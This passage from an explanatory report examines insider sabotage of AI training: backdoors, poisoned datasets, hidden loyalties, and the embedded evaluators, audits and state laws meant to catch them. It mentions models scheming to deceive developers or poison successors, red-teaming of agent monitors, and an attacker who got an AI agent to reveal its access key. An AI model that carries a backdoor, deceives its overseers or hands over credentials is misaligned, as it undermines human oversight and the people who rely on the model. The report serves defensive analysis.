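| Users of xz | Their own copy | Binary and source | Yes |
| Orion customers | Their own copy | Binary | Yes |
| Users of a fully open model, such as Olmo 3 | Their own copy | Weights, data, code and checkpoints | Yes |
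| Users of an open-weight model | Their own copy | Weights | Yes |
| Customers of a closed model | The company's copy | Its answers | Yes |
| Staff using an internal model | The company's copy | Whatever their job allows | Rarely |
| Outside assessors inside a company | The company's copy | Agreed models and records | Yes, after redactions |

A customer of a closed model is worse off than an Orion customer because she never receives the file. She can ask questions and publish the answers, but in the blind search by Marks and colleagues, the one team with only this kind of access failed to find the hidden objective. She also can't keep an old version. Freund could demonstrate the slowdown by timing one login with the clean library and another with the backdoored one, but once a company retires a model, its customers can't compare it with the new one.

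Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep it, scan it for triggers and train it further, and the developer can't quietly replace their copy. Without the training data, though, they will struggle to trace odd behaviour to its cause. Projects that also publish their data, such as Olmo 3 and Apertus, give outsiders roughly the access Freund had.

When a company uses a model only internally, the fewest people are in a position to notice sabotage, and the model may be helping to build the next one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release therefore comes too late. By then, a misaligned model might already have tried to poison its successor. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it tests AI models for scheming and wants the access it recommends, but its point about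 timing is sound.

Outsiders have had some access to internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies were misaligned, not whether an employee had tampered with them.

### A second reader

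Colleagues are usually the most likely to notice. A company can require a second person to approve every change to training data, code and settings. The xz project would have struggled to follow such a rule because Jia Tan's only fellow maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an overstretched volunteer. An AI company pays its post-training staff and knows who they are. But only a few of them may understand a particular dataset, and they may all be working towards the same release date. They also learn to trust one another through months of useful work, as Collin learned to trust Jia Tan.

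The second reader may also have too much to read. At one conversation a minute, she could read about 240 in an afternoon. If half the dataset showed a planted behaviour, as in some of the AuditBench training sets, she would see about 120 examples and have a fair chance of spotting the pattern. If an insider had hidden 250 examples among 100,000 conversations, she would have only a 45% chance of seeing one, and a single example might look harmless.

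The review rule also has to require at least two people. Otherwise, one engineer could have an AI agent write a change and another agent review it, while controlling both.

Separation of duties means dividing among different people the jobs that would let one person both carry out an attack and hide it. Jia Tan both wrote code for xz and published its releases. In AI training, the person who prepares a dataset should not also be able to change the filters, sign the finished weights and manage the logs.

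Separating control of logs is especially important because an administrator who can delete entries can erase the record of her own login. ByteDance's researchers identified a suspect almost immediately from login records, which would have been useless if he had been able to edit them. A company can protect these records by immediately copying each entry to a system that another team controls.

METR, which handles AI companies' secrets, has a similar arrangement. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says most of its systems send their logs to a central service, which looks for compromised accounts and unauthorised access to data. METR takes other steps typical of an insider-risk programme: it checks the backgrounds of new staff, reviews who has access to what, and lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see its output.

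Banerjee and Aarne want AI developers to have such programmes too. They also want US intelligence agencies to test the developers' infrastructure and private security companies to try to poison frontier models. Trying to poison the models would test the developers' checks, as Karger and Schell's harmless trap door tested those on Multics, and would provide much better evidence of whether the checks work than a written policy does.

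Some of the most detailed outside tests of internal controls in 2026 concerned AI agents. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises, at Anthropic in March and OpenAI in October, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents' work inside the company. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times, but these exercises give little evidence about how well a company monitors its engineers.

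### When the insider runs the company

An engineer is a weak reviewer of a change that came from her boss's boss. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a chief executive who secretly makes a powerful model loyal to himself, then uses it to influence policy and public debate. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of what can happen when leaders face too little accountability.

The Volkswagen emissions case is the closest parallel. The company's diesel cars contained hidden software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Volkswagen had put the software there itself, so its internal approvals and signatures offered no protection. Researchers exposed it by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, which they could do because, like Freund, they had the product and could run it outside the official test.

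The legal deterrent is also uncertain. According to Banerjee and Aarne, US economic espionage law clearly applies when an insider works for a foreign government. Other cases would probably fall under the main computer-crime statute, but they know of no case that tested it against an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access. Prosecuting an executive who had the authority to approve the change might be even harder.

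Controls on executives therefore depend on people whom they can't easily overrule or dismiss, such as independent directors, outside assessors and regulators.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and called on other developers to do the same. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which covers "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, so the evaluators' work could include checking for tampering.

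Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that its arrangement for independent evaluators had begun with METR. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive material.

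In its first large assessment from inside Anthropic, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

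Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

If METR found a backdoor under the same terms, it could probably announce the conclusion, but other researchers might not be able to confirm it. Anyone with the affected library could check Freund's findings once he published them.

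Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke METR's access at any time.

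Authority matters less for noticing a backdoor than for stopping a release. Freund found the xz backdoor without any authority over the project. The shortage of staff is a more serious problem, since FireEye needed a far larger team to trace its intruder to Orion. Six people with many other questions to answer could follow up a suspicion, but they could not routinely check every dataset and training run. Anthropic could end METR's access just as an investigation became uncomfortable, although outsiders would then have reason to suspect a problem.

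More evaluators are coming. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

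On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms. Depending on the assignment, assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the assignments in more detail.

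| Assessor | Assignment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to undermine their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests after post-training capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site, with findings for OpenAI and the public |
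| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

None of these assignments is to look for tampering by staff, though an assessor might still come across it. METR, for instance, could find a planted behaviour among its samples. Apollo will see records of the changes OpenAI made to its models' training, so it might notice a behaviour that none of those changes explains. But nobody is assigned to confirm that a training run used the data and code that staff had approved.

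The terms also limit what assessors can do with a tip. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. An engineer who suspected a colleague could alert Apollo, but Apollo would need to find the evidence in records it was allowed to see. OpenAI can also ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

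OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Mowshowitz agrees, though he approves of the four organisations chosen. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

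A narrow scope hampers a search for sabotage more than it hampers most evaluations. FireEye could follow its leads to Orion because nobody had limited in advance which of its own systems it could examine. An assessor who has to ask for each new set of records may be asking the people whose work is under suspicion.

### Outside auditors by the end of December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The companies signed a White House accord on AI in September and agreed the dates with the government on December 3. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

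By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant partly to stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This again concerns what models do, and an auditor hired to "monitor model safety" might never look at the training data.

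The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by the end of January. Such a committee could help if an executive were the suspect, as long as assessors and employees could reach it without going through that executive.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by people inside or outside the company. The law leaves the choice of controls to the developer.

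Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company that found a backdoor before anyone was hurt would probably not have to report it as an unauthorised modification. The company might still have to report a model with a scheming secret loyalty, because critical safety incidents also include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

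From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. In both states, the countdown starts only when the developer learns of the incident. SolarWinds did not learn of the backdoor in its software until months after shipping it.

Whistleblowers may start the process sooner. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Officers and directors normally receive regular summaries of these reports, but the law sensibly makes an exception for any of them whom a report accuses, in case an executive is dishonest.

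The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The person who notices strange examples in a dataset may well be an ordinary data engineer, who would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 and are mandatory, unlike those under the White House accord. If auditors judge each company against its own published framework, they will look for tampering only as thoroughly as that framework requires.

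### Does wider access create more insiders?

Every assessor with a company login is another person an attacker could recruit, impersonate or steal from. An outside organisation may also have weaker security than the AI company it evaluates, and one that works for several developers is an attractive target.

ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* describes how an attacker found an exposed METR system, asked the AI agent running on it for its access key, and used the key for three weeks. METR did not notice because its normal work uses so much computing that the theft did not stand out. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attacker obtained no sensitive information. An insider's unauthorised training job could likewise blend into an AI company's normal workload.

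The objection that an assessor could be a spy is stronger for leaks than for sabotage. An assessor can do most of her work with read-only access to data, code and logs, but planting a backdoor requires write access. Read access could still expose how a company filters its data, but a spy among six assessors who can't alter anything is less dangerous to a training run than a spy among the engineers who can.

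Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by making assessors work on company machines, as Anthropic does with METR, and by letting them see the most sensitive records only on site. But assessors then depend on the company's own systems to show them accurate records. Thompson's colleagues would have had the same problem if he had rigged the tools they used to examine his compiler.

Outsiders can do some checks without seeing anything confidential. A company could send an assessor the hash of each dataset when staff approve it and of each checkpoint when training produces it. A hash of a large file reveals practically nothing about the contents, so a leak would do little harm. The assessor would hold a dated record that nobody at the company, including the chief executive, could change. An auditor could use it to detect whether someone later swapped the model or changed the approved data.
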